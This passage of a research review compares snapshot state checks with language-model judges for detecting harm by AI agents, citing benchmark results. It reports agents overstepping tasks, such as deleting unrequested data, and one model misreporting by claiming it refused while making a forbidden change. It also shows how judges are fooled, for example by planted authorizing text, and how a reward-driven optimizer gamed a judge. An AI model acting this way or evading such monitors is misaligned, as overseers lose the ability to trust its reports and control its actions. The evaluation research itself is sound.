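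1. Load a fresh database with known contents and save a snapshot of every table.
2. Run the agent, then save a second snapshot before the sandbox shuts down and deletes everything.
3. Ignore columns that change on their own, such as timestamps. Match the rows in the two snapshots by their ID numbers and list every row that the run added, removed or altered.
4. Remove the changes that the task permits from the list. Whatever remains counts as damage.

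A check of the final state only works if the sandbox behaves the same way every time. Khurdi replayed identical actions on five fresh copies and found that only the clock times differed. The tests also showed that the sandbox's query tool returned only the first 100 rows of a table unless the query set a higher limit. A snapshot of the customer database cut off at 100 rows would miss most of the 1,200 deletions.

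Files, permissions and messages need snapshots too. Code can compare the names, contents and permissions of files, but it can compare outgoing messages only if the sandbox keeps a copy of everything the agent sends. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built checkers for 33 desktop applications. The checkers read saved files, browsers' debugging interfaces and the small databases in which programs store their settings. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares data, user roles, access rights and settings. Before the trials, the researchers planted known damage in each type of database and confirmed that the comparison found it.

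### One named harm or any unexpected change

Early state checks for agents measured task success. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates a shop and an airline, a run passes only if the final database is identical to one annotated outcome and the agent's replies contain certain facts, such as a price. Each request must therefore have exactly one right outcome, so the researchers ran each shop task more than 40 times and reworded requests that proved ambiguous. They acknowledge that an agent can pass while breaking the rules, for instance by issuing a return before the customer has confirmed it.

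An exact comparison catches every extra change in the database, but it also counts unfinished work, as the careful-completion baseline does. AppWorld, a simulated world of apps and people that Trivedi, Khot and colleagues also released in 2024, combined tests of the state with checks for unexpected modifications, according to *Task Success Is Not Enough*. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, similarly specifies both the changes a task should produce and the collateral changes it forbids.

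A tester can check the final state for one named harm, such as "accounts numbered 9000 or above are missing from the live database", or for any change that the task doesn't permit. If an agent leaves those accounts in place but deletes the firm's only backup, the second check alone detects the deletion.

Khurdi's results show how much the choice of checks can matter. In one task, the agent is asked to reopen an IT incident and move a planned system change to its next stage, but a review board has not approved the change. The agent should reopen the incident and leave the planned change alone. The sandbox's original checks covered only whether the incident was open and whether the planned change was still at the same stage. Across the three models in the main test, Khurdi's comparison found 20 damaging runs, 18 of which had passed the original checks. In those 18, the agent had left the stage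 alone but edited something else, such as the description or the implementation plan.

However, an edited description may not hurt anybody, so these 18 runs are better evidence of missed permission violations than of missed harm. Khurdi grades severity by the kind of change, regardless of how many rows it affected. One run reassigned 189 support cases it should have left alone and still received the lowest severity grade, because reassigning a single case is minor. Flagging every unexpected change finds more, but somebody still has to decide which changes matter.

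### Harmful success in VeriHarm-Bench

*VeriHarm-Bench*, from November 2026, uses rules for named harms. Its designers began with 200 ordinary shell-scripting tasks. A language model made a small change to each request, either leaving something vague or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a test for a harm that might follow. An agent then attempted the new version. The designers kept the task if the agent passed the original tests of success and also caused the harm. Otherwise, the language model revised its proposal, up to five attempts. This produced 1,046 candidates, and the benchmark consists of the 150 that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rated highest on average. These two models had also proposed the changes and written the harm tests.

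One original task asks for a script that adds the contents of a source file to another file and can be run more than once. The changed version adds that the script should not add the same content again. In the designers' example, an agent meets this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change. The script passes the success test, but the harm test detects the empty file.

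Four stronger agents, none of them used to build the benchmark, then attempted each task once. "Harmful success" means the agent completed the task and caused the designated harm.

| Agent's model | Task completed | Harmful success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
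| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

A task entered the benchmark only if some agent had already caused harm on it, so these rates don't apply to everyday work. But they show that stronger agents often make the same mistakes as the weaker ones used in the search.

Some of the harm tests are also questionable. Three people reviewed 25 of the 150 tasks, and a majority judged that 21 of them (84%) had a realistic request, an unintended harm and a correct test. If 84% of all 150 tasks are valid, and every invalid one was counted as a harm, the average rate of harmful success on the valid tasks would still be about 50%. It can be hard to decide what counts as a harm. For example, one changed request asks the agent to make sure that permission problems never block a script, wherever it runs. The test records a harm if every user on the machine can modify the script or the file it manages. Giving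 every user that access is careless, but it is arguably close to what the user asked for.

The benchmark has other limits, which its designers acknowledge. Each test covers one designated harm, so an agent that avoids it but deletes something else is credited with a safe success. The tests also check only the final state, so they miss a permission that the agent loosens and later restores. Both limits make the reported harm rates too low. The score also doesn't account for severity, so emptying a scratch file counts as much as exposing a password.

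### Repeatable, cheap and independent of the agent's account

A state check always returns the same verdict for the same final state, so other researchers can reproduce a score exactly. It is also fast and cheap to run. Khurdi's program saved all 10,633 rows of the customer-service database in 0.3 seconds. VeriHarm-Bench cost about $1,224 in model fees to build, but researchers can use its tests to score a new agent without paying for a language model to judge the runs.

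What the agent says about its own conduct doesn't affect the result of a final-state check. In the task with the unapproved system change, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while declaring that it had refused, so anyone relying on its closing messages would have recorded those runs as safe refusals. The behaviour may be peculiar to that family of models, since only 1 of 16 damaging runs by two others included such a declaration.

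A checker can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks to test their checkers and traced 76 wrong verdicts to the checking code. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of them, and the final checkers agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks. These checkers measured task success, but harm checks are the same kind of program and need the same testing.

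### Harm by an unforeseen route

If a rule searches a shared folder for a stolen payroll file by name, an agent that saves the file there as "meeting notes" will pass the check.

In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) tested this weakness with tasks from DecodingTrust-Arena, a benchmark that instructs the agent to do harm, such as stealing data. They kept each harm the same but changed how the agent was to carry it out. On the file-system tasks, the benchmark's rules caught 8 of 44 confirmed harms. When only the destination folder changed, the rules caught none of eight. The researchers chose variants that the rules were not written to catch, so these figures show how brittle the rules are but don't measure how often they would fail in normal use.

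Comparing the whole state would reveal the stolen file under any name, in any folder the snapshot covers. Setia and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison would catch their variants, and that its remaining weakness is whatever it doesn't cover.

### Damage that vanishes or arrives late

Two snapshots can't show that an agent opened a private folder to everyone and later locked it again, or that it deleted accounts and then restored them. A log of every write would show the changes in both cases. Zhang and colleagues, whose program checks database changes before they become permanent, also distinguish a record of each write from a comparison that captures only the net change.

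Damage can also occur after the check. If an agent schedules a job to delete records at midnight, a snapshot taken at 5 p.m. still contains every record. In one of Setia and colleagues' tasks, the agent installed a keylogger, a program that records what a user types, but its effect had not yet appeared when a language model inspected the sandbox. Running the check later helps, but the tester can't wait indefinitely. A better precaution is to include the causes of future damage in the snapshot. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* includes retention settings, which determine when a database deletes old records, so the check can detect a shortened retention period before any records disappear.

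### Deletions without an earlier snapshot

Code that reads only the final state cannot distinguish a deleted contract from one that never existed. Setia and colleagues saw the same problem with a language model that had access to the sandbox after a run but no record of its earlier contents. The model could not detect that the agent had deleted some documents.

The opposite mistake is to blame the agent for old damage. In another of the study's tasks, a file that directs web addresses to servers already contained hostile entries when the run began. The code that supplied the correct answers counted these entries as harm by the agent, because it could not distinguish them from entries the agent had added. A snapshot taken after setup and before the agent's first action prevents both errors.

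### Effects outside the snapshot

Comparing the stored data before and after a run misses private information that the agent reveals in a reply. If a customer asks where a parcel is and the agent gives another customer's home address, no file or database row changes. The checks on replies in τ-bench would also miss this leak, because they test only for facts that must appear. For *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, the researchers planned to measure whether protected rows appeared in the agent's output, but they never added this to the scoring code. A tester can plant a fake secret and search the replies for it, although an exact search might miss a paraphrase.

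Outside services cause a similar problem. If an agent sends a payment request and the reply gets lost, the firm's own records may not show whether the money moved. Zhang and colleagues' program returns "indeterminate" when it cannot confirm that it captured every relevant change. Harm checks should have that option too, since otherwise a run can look safe because the check missed some of the changes.

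Some results are inside the sandbox but hard to check with code. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks from their benchmark because each had at least one requirement that depended on appearance, such as whether an arrow in a diagram joined the right two boxes.

### Legitimate changes flagged as harm

The main drawback of flagging every unexpected change is false alarms. For example, the check flags accounts that simulated customers open during a run, unless the tester permits them.

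Khurdi warns of a less obvious error, in which the check counts an edit that the user requested as damage. Suppose the task is to close a support case, and the tester permits edits to any case whose status is "open". By the time the code compares the snapshots, the agent has changed the status to "closed", so the case no longer matches the rule. The rule should identify the case by something that the task can't change, such as its ID number.

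To catch such mistakes, Khurdi tested every task with scripted runs before any model attempted it. One script did the job correctly and had to pass, another caused damage that the code had to flag, and a third failed without doing harm. These tests should check for permissions that are too broad as well as too narrow. If the tester permits all new accounts to accommodate the simulated customers, an agent that fills the live database with fake accounts will pass.

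## How accurate are language models as judges of an agent's actions?

A trajectory judge is a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent acted unsafely. It can detect problems that leave no trace in the final state, such as the skipped check in the lucky run or a customer's address revealed in a reply. In published tests, judges' accuracy ranges from barely better than chance to about that of a single human annotator.

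### What a judge reads and returns

The tester gives the judge all or part of the trajectory, a rubric that defines unsafe behaviour, and a set of permitted answers. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a simple version in which the judge received the text of one policy, the relevant part of a conversation and the evidence from the agent's tools. The judge answered "violation" or "no violation" and gave a one-sentence reason.

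In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, Wang and Gao (2026) used a scale from 1 (clearly safe) to 5 (severe or actual harm) and counted any score of 3 or more as unsafe. A lower cut-off would catch more harm but raise more false alarms. Under their rubric, a harmful action is still unsafe if the user consented to it, and an agent that encounters an attacker's instruction hasn't necessarily followed it.

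To validate a judge, people label a sample of the same trajectories. Two of them usually work independently, since a judge can hardly be expected to match people who don't agree with each other. Three figures then describe the judge's errors:

- Recall is the share of unsafe runs that it flags.
- Specificity is the share of safe runs that it leaves unflagged.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

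### A judge that missed half the unsafe runs

*OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 356 tasks involving files, a command line, a web browser and messages to simulated colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read each agent's reasoning and actions and labelled the run "safe", "unsafe and complete", "unsafe but incomplete" or "failure", which meant that the agent never reached the dangerous part of the task. The "unsafe but incomplete" label covers attempts like the blocked run, which would pass a check of the final state.

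Two experts labelled 100 randomly chosen runs by a GPT-4o agent and agreed with each other 94% of the time. The table combines the two unsafe labels. The fine-tuned judge is a smaller model that other researchers had trained to assess agents' safety, and it has no "failure" label.

| Rater | Safe | Unsafe | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.6% | 71.7% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.7% | 35.9% | 42.4% |
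| Fine-tuned judge | 18.5% | 81.5% | – |

GPT-4.1 disagreed with the experts on 39.1% of the runs. It called only half as many runs unsafe as they did, so its recall was at most 50%. It often missed cases where the agent called tools to carry out an unsafe request without agreeing to it in words. It also mistook login problems and failed tool calls for failed tasks, even when the agent had recovered and reached the unsafe part of the task. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore treat their reported unsafe rates for seven models, 49% to 73%, as lower bounds.

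The fine-tuned judge disagreed with the experts less often, on 26.1% of runs. But it disagreed on 26.0% of the runs that the experts did not consider failures, while a judge that always answered "unsafe" would have disagreed on only 9.6% of them.

### A judge that raised three false alarms for every real violation

The judge in *PROBE* made the opposite error. Mishra and colleagues trained a small language model, the auditor, to play an airline customer and lead a booking agent into breaking as many of 20 policies as possible. Fixed rules could detect violations of 16 policies. The judge helped decide whether the agent had broken the other four, which required it to mention premium options, suggest return flights, keep internal pricing codes secret, and get the customer's confirmation before changing anything.

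When the researchers ran the judge repeatedly on 50 conversations, more than 90% of its labels stayed the same. That showed only that it was consistent. Two of the paper's authors then labelled 208 cases by hand and disagreed on just one. On the other 207, their labels compare with the judge's as follows:

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
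| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge flagged 77% of the cases, while people flagged 20%. Its recall was 90%, but its precision was 24% and its specificity 27%. It agreed with people on 39.6% of the cases, whereas answering "no violation" every time would have matched them on 80%. Precision varied by policy, from 65% for premium options to zero for the confirmation policy, which the researchers had rated critical.

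Training against the judge made the false alarms more frequent under one training method but not under a second. The auditor earned a reward for each violation, so it could gain by producing conversations that the judge wrongly flagged. Under the first method, flagged violations of the confirmation policy rose from 133 to 302 during training, and a fixed rule confirmed none of them. The agent rarely attempted a change that could have broken the policy. In the final test of that auditor, the agent searched for flights 461 times and made only nine calls to hold or book one.

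The researchers then rescored every auditor with fixed rules alone. The best auditors' coverage, the share of the 20 policies that they got the agent to break at least once, fell only from 60% to 55%, and no auditor changed rank. Coverage changed little because one genuine violation is enough to count a policy as broken, however many false alarms there are. The raw number of violations is less reliable because every false alarm adds to it. Fixed rules, however, may miss violations that depend on the meaning of what the agent wrote.

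### Mistakes too small to see

Language models make similar errors when they judge whether an agent completed its task. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, a language-model judge matched human verdicts on 95 of 120 desktop tasks, while code matched them on 113. The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the important steps, then examined the screenshots from those steps and could request more.

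Some of the errors the judge missed were tiny on screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell when they belonged in two. Others had scrolled out of view in a terminal window. On single checklist items, the judge agreed with people 92.2% of the time, while the code agreed with them 97.3% of the time. The difference is larger for whole tasks because a task passes only if every item does, and the benchmark's tasks average about seven items.

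However, part of the code's lead came from using a language model. Before the automatic repairs described earlier, the code agreed with people on 85.2% of the tasks. Those repairs began with disagreements between the code and a language model that had inspected the same runs. A judge can therefore help find bugs in a checker even if it is less accurate than the finished checker.

### One judge, four collections

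A judge's accuracy on one set of trajectories poorly predicts its accuracy on another. Wang and Gao tested five judges on 5,219 trajectories from four collections. The table shows the two with the best average scores, GLM-5.2 and JEV. GLM-5.2 is a general language model that explains its verdicts, while JEV returns only fixed-format answers with probabilities.

| Collection | GLM-5.2: precision | GLM-5.2: recall | JEV: precision | JEV: recall |
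|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 99.2% | 88.2% | 92.6% | 84.7% |
| ATBench500 | 96.6% | 77.3% | 88.9% | 99.2% |
| TraceSafe | 92.2% | 59.6% | 72.2% | 63.8% |
| MCPHunt | 79.8% | 31.2% | 54.7% | 69.1% |

GLM-5.2 found 88% of the unsafe runs in R-Judge but only 31% in MCPHunt, which concerns data that agents carry from one service to another. MCPHunt's runs are also longer, with a median of 12 steps compared with 3 in R-Judge.

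These figures leave out trajectories for which the judge returned no valid answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave valid answers for only 58.8% of all trajectories, and its 98.7% accuracy on ATBench500 is based on 151 of the 500 trajectories. Replacing missing answers with a default can be worse. *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote a code-quality judge's instructions to bring the judge's ratings closer to reference scores. At one point, the program replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, and the scoring software entered 3 out of 5 each time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the program kept the placeholder.

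### Correcting a harm rate for the judge's errors

If a tester knows a judge's recall and specificity, the true harm rate can be estimated from the share of runs it flags. Flags come from two sources, harmful runs that the judge catches and harmless runs that it flags by mistake. With h as the true harm rate,

flagged share = recall × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h)

Solving for h gives

h = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

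This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and long used to correct for errors in diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the judge must do better than random guessing. Otherwise, the estimator's denominator is zero or negative.

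For *PROBE*, the flagged share is 0.768, recall is 0.905 and specificity is 0.267:

h = (0.768 + 0.267 − 1) ÷ (0.905 + 0.267 − 1) = 0.035 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 0.20

This necessarily matches the rate that people found, because the recall and specificity come from the same 207 cases, so the match is no evidence that the method works. The method becomes useful when the judge scores thousands of runs that nobody has labelled.

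The correction still wouldn't be very useful with this judge, because the denominator is so small that minor changes in the flagged share change the estimate a lot. If the judge flagged 75% of new runs, the estimated violation rate would be about 10%, and if it flagged 80%, the estimate would be 39%. Recall and specificity are also uncertain, so the 95% interval around the 20% estimate runs from zero to about 60% under Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of runs. A judge with the same recall and a specificity of 95%, validated on as many cases, would narrow that to about four percentage points either way.

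Specificity matters most when harm is rare. If 1% of runs are harmful and a judge has 90% recall and 95% specificity, it flags 5.85% of runs, nearly six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flags are false alarms. The uncertainty in the corrected rate then comes mostly from the estimate of specificity, so the tester should put most of the labelling effort into harmless runs. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labelled cases of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

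### When the correction misleads

The correction still works if harm is more common in the labelled sample than in the new runs, provided that the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. However, these may differ between agents. Suppose two agents each cause harm in 10% of runs, and a judge has 90% recall for both. Its specificity is 95% for the first agent, which writes little, and 85% for the second, whose long discussions of risk sometimes look like evidence of wrongdoing. The judge flags 13.5% of the first agent's runs and 22.5% of the second's. If the tester corrects both figures with the first agent's error rates, the estimates are 10% and 21%, so the second agent wrongly appears to cause harm about twice as often.

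Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found differences of this kind with real judges, although the judges were marking exam answers. On biology questions, one judge's recall plus specificity minus 1 was 0.53 for answers from one model and 0.18 for answers from another. Applying the same correction to both models in a comparison could reverse the result and produce a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to share them. That removes much of the saving in human labels, at least until the tester has shown that the rates are stable.

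The same problem arises between domains. A tester who measured GLM-5.2's recall on R-Judge and used it to correct a harm rate from MCPHunt would greatly underestimate how many unsafe runs the judge missed.

### Why always answering "unsafe" can score well

Studies often summarize a judge's accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

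Consider a judge that answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe run, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of all runs that are unsafe, π. Substituting these values gives

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

R-Judge tests whether models can classify stored trajectories as safe or unsafe. Of its 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on R-Judge in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. Five scored below that baseline, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702 because it missed many unsafe ones.

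F1 does not directly count safe runs that the judge correctly labels safe. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, does count them. A judge that gives every run the same label has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as random guessing. At 0.5, the denominator of the correction formula is zero, so the judge's flags contain no information about the harm rate.

Flagging every case as unsafe earns a higher F1 score when more of the cases are unsafe, which makes F1 scores hard to compare across datasets. In *PROBE*, where 20% of the cases were violations, flagging everything would score 0.34, and the judge scored 0.38. If 90% of a dataset were unsafe, flagging everything would score 0.95.

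### Showing the judge similar cases

Asking a judge to reason at greater length doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, got much better results by also showing the judge similar cases that people had already labelled. Their method has three stages:

1. A language model tags every trajectory in a collection with its setting, the type of risk and how the agent behaved.
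2. The program groups similar trajectories and picks a typical one from each group, about a tenth of the collection in all. The model sees the human label for each of these and writes out the reasoning that leads to it.
3. For each new trajectory, the program finds the eight typical cases with the most similar content, keeps the three whose tags match best, and shows them to the judge with their reasoning.

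Giving Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking similar examples with step-by-step reasoning raised its F1 as a judge on R-Judge from 82.3 to 96.3 out of 100. Its accuracy reached 96.1%, about the same as the 95.7% average for a single human annotator. Step-by-step reasoning without examples lowered F1 to 81.0, because the judge caught more unsafe runs but also flagged improbable risks. Similar examples without the reasoning gave an F1 of 83.7, and randomly chosen examples with the reasoning gave 85.1.

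The examples came from the same collection as the test cases, although the researchers excluded them from scoring. The result therefore shows that a judge can learn to apply one group's standard to similar cases, but not that it would be as accurate on a new kind of agent, for which no labelled cases exist.

The strictness of the labels makes a large difference to a judge's measured accuracy. Luo and colleagues also built a benchmark in which people labelled the ambiguous trajectories twice, once strictly and once leniently. Without the examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 was 87.3 under the strict labels and 74.9 under the lenient ones. Some of a judge's apparent errors are therefore disagreements about how strict to be.

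Rewriting the rubric seems to help less. Wahi reports that six rounds of rewriting did not keep improving a code-quality judge's agreement with reference scores, and that the only reliable gain came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output. Most of the reference scores came from another model, so the result is weak evidence about agreement with people. Wahi now treats the judge's verdicts as advisory and lets fixed checks overrule its approval.

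### Setting a limit on false alarms

Another approach is to leave the judge unchanged and choose the cut-off so that false alarms stay below a stated rate. This is harder when a judge scores a run after every step, because each step is another chance for a false alarm. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless run of 20 steps would trigger at least one about 18% of the time.

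*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a cut-off based on the highest score in each run. The tester collects labelled runs that ended well, records the highest warning score each one reached, and sets the cut-off so that few such runs would ever exceed it. To make the alarms more sensitive, the method estimates how much more likely the whole sequence of scores so far would be in a bad run than in a good one, rather than using the judge's latest score directly.

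The guarantee requires a minimum number of good runs:

n ≥ ln(δ) ÷ ln(1 − α)

Here α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and δ is the chance that the cut-off produces a higher one. If both are 5%, the tester needs at least 59 good runs. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm. The guarantee applies only if new runs resemble the labelled ones.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on task success with six datasets and three agents. It kept false alarms under control and caught more failing runs than simpler cut-offs did. To apply the method to harm, a tester would use harmless runs as the good runs, and these are easy to collect. But a limit on false alarms does not limit how much harm the judge misses, because a judge that never flags anything would satisfy it. The same method can limit missed harms instead, but the tester would then need at least 59 labelled runs in which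 the agent caused harm.

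## What happens when state checks and language-model judges score the same runs?

If a state check and a trajectory judge disagree about a run, the cause could be the difference in evidence or the difference between code and a model. A tester can separate these by considering all four combinations:

| | Reads the trajectory | Reads the state |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | A rule that a check must come before every deletion | A comparison of snapshots from before and after the run |
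| Language model | A trajectory judge | A model that searches the sandbox for damage |

According to Setia and colleagues, researchers had already used language models to search an environment for signs that a task was complete, but not for signs of harm.

### The limits of the evidence and of the reader

No detector can find a harm that leaves its evidence unchanged. Suppose a judge of the customer-database task sees only the agent's final message, which says that the test accounts are gone. The lucky run and the harmful run can both end with that message, so the judge has no basis for telling them apart. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) calls such errors "view-blind". It takes clean runs, plants an error in a copy of each, and calculates

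Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of clean runs flagged

On average, Δ is zero for a view-blind error, however capable the model is. A judge that flags 20% of all runs at random would average 20% recall on these errors, but its average Δ would be zero because its flags don't depend on whether an error occurred.

A language-model judge can miss harm even when it has the evidence. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 125 fixed rules to search agents' tool calls and service logs for forbidden actions. A language-model judge with the full transcript missed 12 of the 27 violations that the rules caught. When the judge was also given the service logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. However, the rules determined what counted as a violation, so the test could not reveal any harms that they missed.

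### The same model with different evidence

Setia and colleagues kept the language model and the definition of harm the same and varied the evidence. They compared three detectors:

- The trajectory judge received the task, every tool call and the agent's final message, and gave its verdict in one response.
- The state reader received tools for inspecting the environment, but not the trajectory. It proposed signs of possible harm and then looked for them.
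- The combined judge received both the tools and the trajectory.

The first two differ in effort as well as evidence because the state reader could investigate over many steps, which may explain some of its advantage.

The runs came from three collections. Two were the file-system and browser tasks of DecodingTrust-Arena, most of which instruct the agent to do harm. The third was OS-Harm, a set of 150 recorded desktop runs that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. For OS-Harm, the state reader had no live machine to inspect, so it used recorded screens and the original files.

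| Collection | Confirmed harms | Both found | State reader only | Trajectory judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The state reader alone finds 78% of the harms, and the trajectory judge alone finds 60%. Together they find 86% when a flag from either one is enough, but only 52% when both must flag the run.

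The state reader's largest advantage was in the browser, where a record of clicks often doesn't show what the clicks did. In one run, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The trajectory showed that the agent had saved a card, but not that it had replaced the user's. Conversely, in eight of the ten cases that only the trajectory judge found, the agent had obeyed a harmful instruction without leaving damage in the environment.

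The pooled percentages depend heavily on the mix of tasks. On OS-Harm, the trajectory judge found 41 harms and the state reader found 39, but the human annotators had worked from the trajectories, which probably favoured the trajectory judge. Few of the harms were unrequested. OS-Harm has only eight cases of an agent's own misbehaviour. The trajectory judge found four of them and the state reader found three.

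### The price in false alarms

On OS-Harm's 86 harmless runs, the trajectory judge raised 6 false alarms and the state reader raised 14. Combining them, so that a run was flagged if either detector flagged it, produced 15. Compared with the trajectory judge alone, the combination found six more harms and raised nine more false alarms. If the error rates stayed the same and only 1% of runs involved harm, about 9% of the trajectory judge's flags would be correct, compared with about 4% of the combination's.

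Neither detector raised a false alarm on the 53 harmless browser runs, but the state reader returned no verdict on 26 of them, mostly because it kept repeating the same search.

The two detectors also tended to miss the same harms. If their misses were independent, they would both have missed about 11 of the 127, but they both missed 18. This matters when a tester doesn't know the true number of harms and tries to estimate it from the overlap, as biologists estimate a fish population by catching, marking and recatching fish. That method multiplies the two detectors' totals and divides by the number both found:

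99 × 76 ÷ 66 = 114

The tester would conclude that the pair had missed about five harms, when it had missed 18.

### Why one judge with everything may do worse

The two separate detectors together found 109 of the 127 harms, while a single judge given both kinds of evidence found 102.

The combined judge also searched much less. On the 150 OS-Harm runs, it averaged 12.6 tool calls, compared with 24.1 for the state reader, although both had the same limit. Only 7.4 of its calls gathered evidence, compared with 18.5 for the state reader. Setia and colleagues conclude that a model with an account of what happened stops looking for evidence itself. In one browser run, the state reader found the harm, but the combined judge, which also had the trajectory, cleared the agent.

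The drop in searching is far too large to be due to chance, but its effect on accuracy is less certain. According to the paper's abstract, the combined judge missed more harms than the state reader alone, but the paper's tables show that it missed fewer overall (the state reader found 99). Some of the skipped searches were probably unnecessary because the trajectory already contained the answer. On part of OS-Harm, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the separate detectors found 25 of 30 harms and the combined judge found 23. Two separate verdicts therefore seem slightly better than a combined one.

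The state reader also costs more than the combined judge. With a cheap DeepSeek model, the state reader cost about $0.036 and took 148 seconds per OS-Harm run, while the combined judge cost $0.021 and took 94 seconds. With GPT-4.1, the costs were $0.51 and $0.27. Using the state reader on 10,000 runs would cost about $360 with DeepSeek and $5,100 with GPT-4.1, plus another model call per run for the trajectory judge. Setia and colleagues recommend using the state reader occasionally to find gaps in cheaper checks.

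### Does authorizing language mislead a judge?

The trajectory includes text from the user and the agent that may influence the judge. Setia and colleagues tested this with two tasks in which the agent copied private files to another folder. They changed the wording of the tasks but kept the harmful command and its result the same.

When the agent was asked to confirm compliance, the trajectory judge caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs. It caught the harm in 1 of 6 after the researchers added an introduction that described an authorized procedure in an isolated laboratory and told the agent to treat every instruction as permitted. On one task, the number of runs in which the judge caught the harm fell from 3 of 3 to 0 of 3.

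With so few runs, the result is not statistically significant. If the introduction had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24). Asking the agent for a fuller account, without the authorizing introduction, did not reduce detection. The state reader and the combined judge caught all six harms under every wording.

The trajectory judge's explanations also support this. On the DecodingTrust tasks, it described the agent as following instructions in 16 of its 31 misses, but in only 1 of its 35 correct detections. These counts come from a keyword search, and a model's stated reason may not be what determined its verdict.

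A judge should sometimes consider permission, because a detector that ignored all authorization would flag even the requested deletion of the 40 test accounts. A tester can give the judge an authorization set written before the run, so it doesn't have to rely on claims in the trajectory. The judge in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Withholding the reasoning removes one source of persuasive text, although a misleading request would still reach the judge.

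### Adding a judge to fixed rules

SABER, Hu and colleagues' benchmark for coding agents, flags a run as harmful if either its fixed rules or a language model finds a violation. Of 6,015 harmful runs, the rules caught 4,198 (69.8%), and only the model caught the other 1,817 (30.2%). The runs that only the model caught included unsafe advice and harm from a series of steps that each looked reasonable. Hu and colleagues don't report how many of the 4,198 the model would also have caught, so the figures don't show which detector is better.

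People checked 360 of the 1,817 decisions that involved the model and agreed with 350. In one of the ten disagreements, the model counted a dangerous command as harm although the agent had only printed it. From this sample, Hu and colleagues estimate that 99.45% of the labels for all 9,308 runs are right, assuming that every label outside those 1,817 decisions is correct. Any false alarms from the rules remain in the results.

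False alarms matter even more in *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tests phone agents. Its fixed checks look for changes to system files and search the screen for sensitive words and patterns, such as credit card numbers. A language model that can process images examines the screenshots and actions. *OS-Sentinel* flags a run if either method detects a problem. The test used 204 runs, half of them unsafe.

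| Model used as judge | Accuracy: judge alone | Accuracy: with fixed checks | F1: judge alone | F1: with fixed checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 60.8% | 56.0 | 66.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 60.2% | 71.7% | 57.1 | 73.0 |

GPT-4o's F1 rose by ten points while its accuracy stayed the same. These scores imply that the combination caught about 27 more unsafe runs and raised about 27 more false alarms. Labelling every run unsafe would have given a slightly higher F1, 66.7. The combination with Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught about 24 more unsafe runs with almost no extra false alarms. As Setia and colleagues point out, the two parts differ in what they read and how they read it, so the test can't show which difference helped.

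Adding a fixed check to a language-model judge may provide more information than adding a second judge. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of language-model judges mostly agreed at above 0.85, while the judges agreed with a mechanical detector of unsafe tool calls at about 0.81 to 0.85. But the gap is small, and a detector can also disagree with the judges because the detector is wrong.

### When the same action can be safe or harmful

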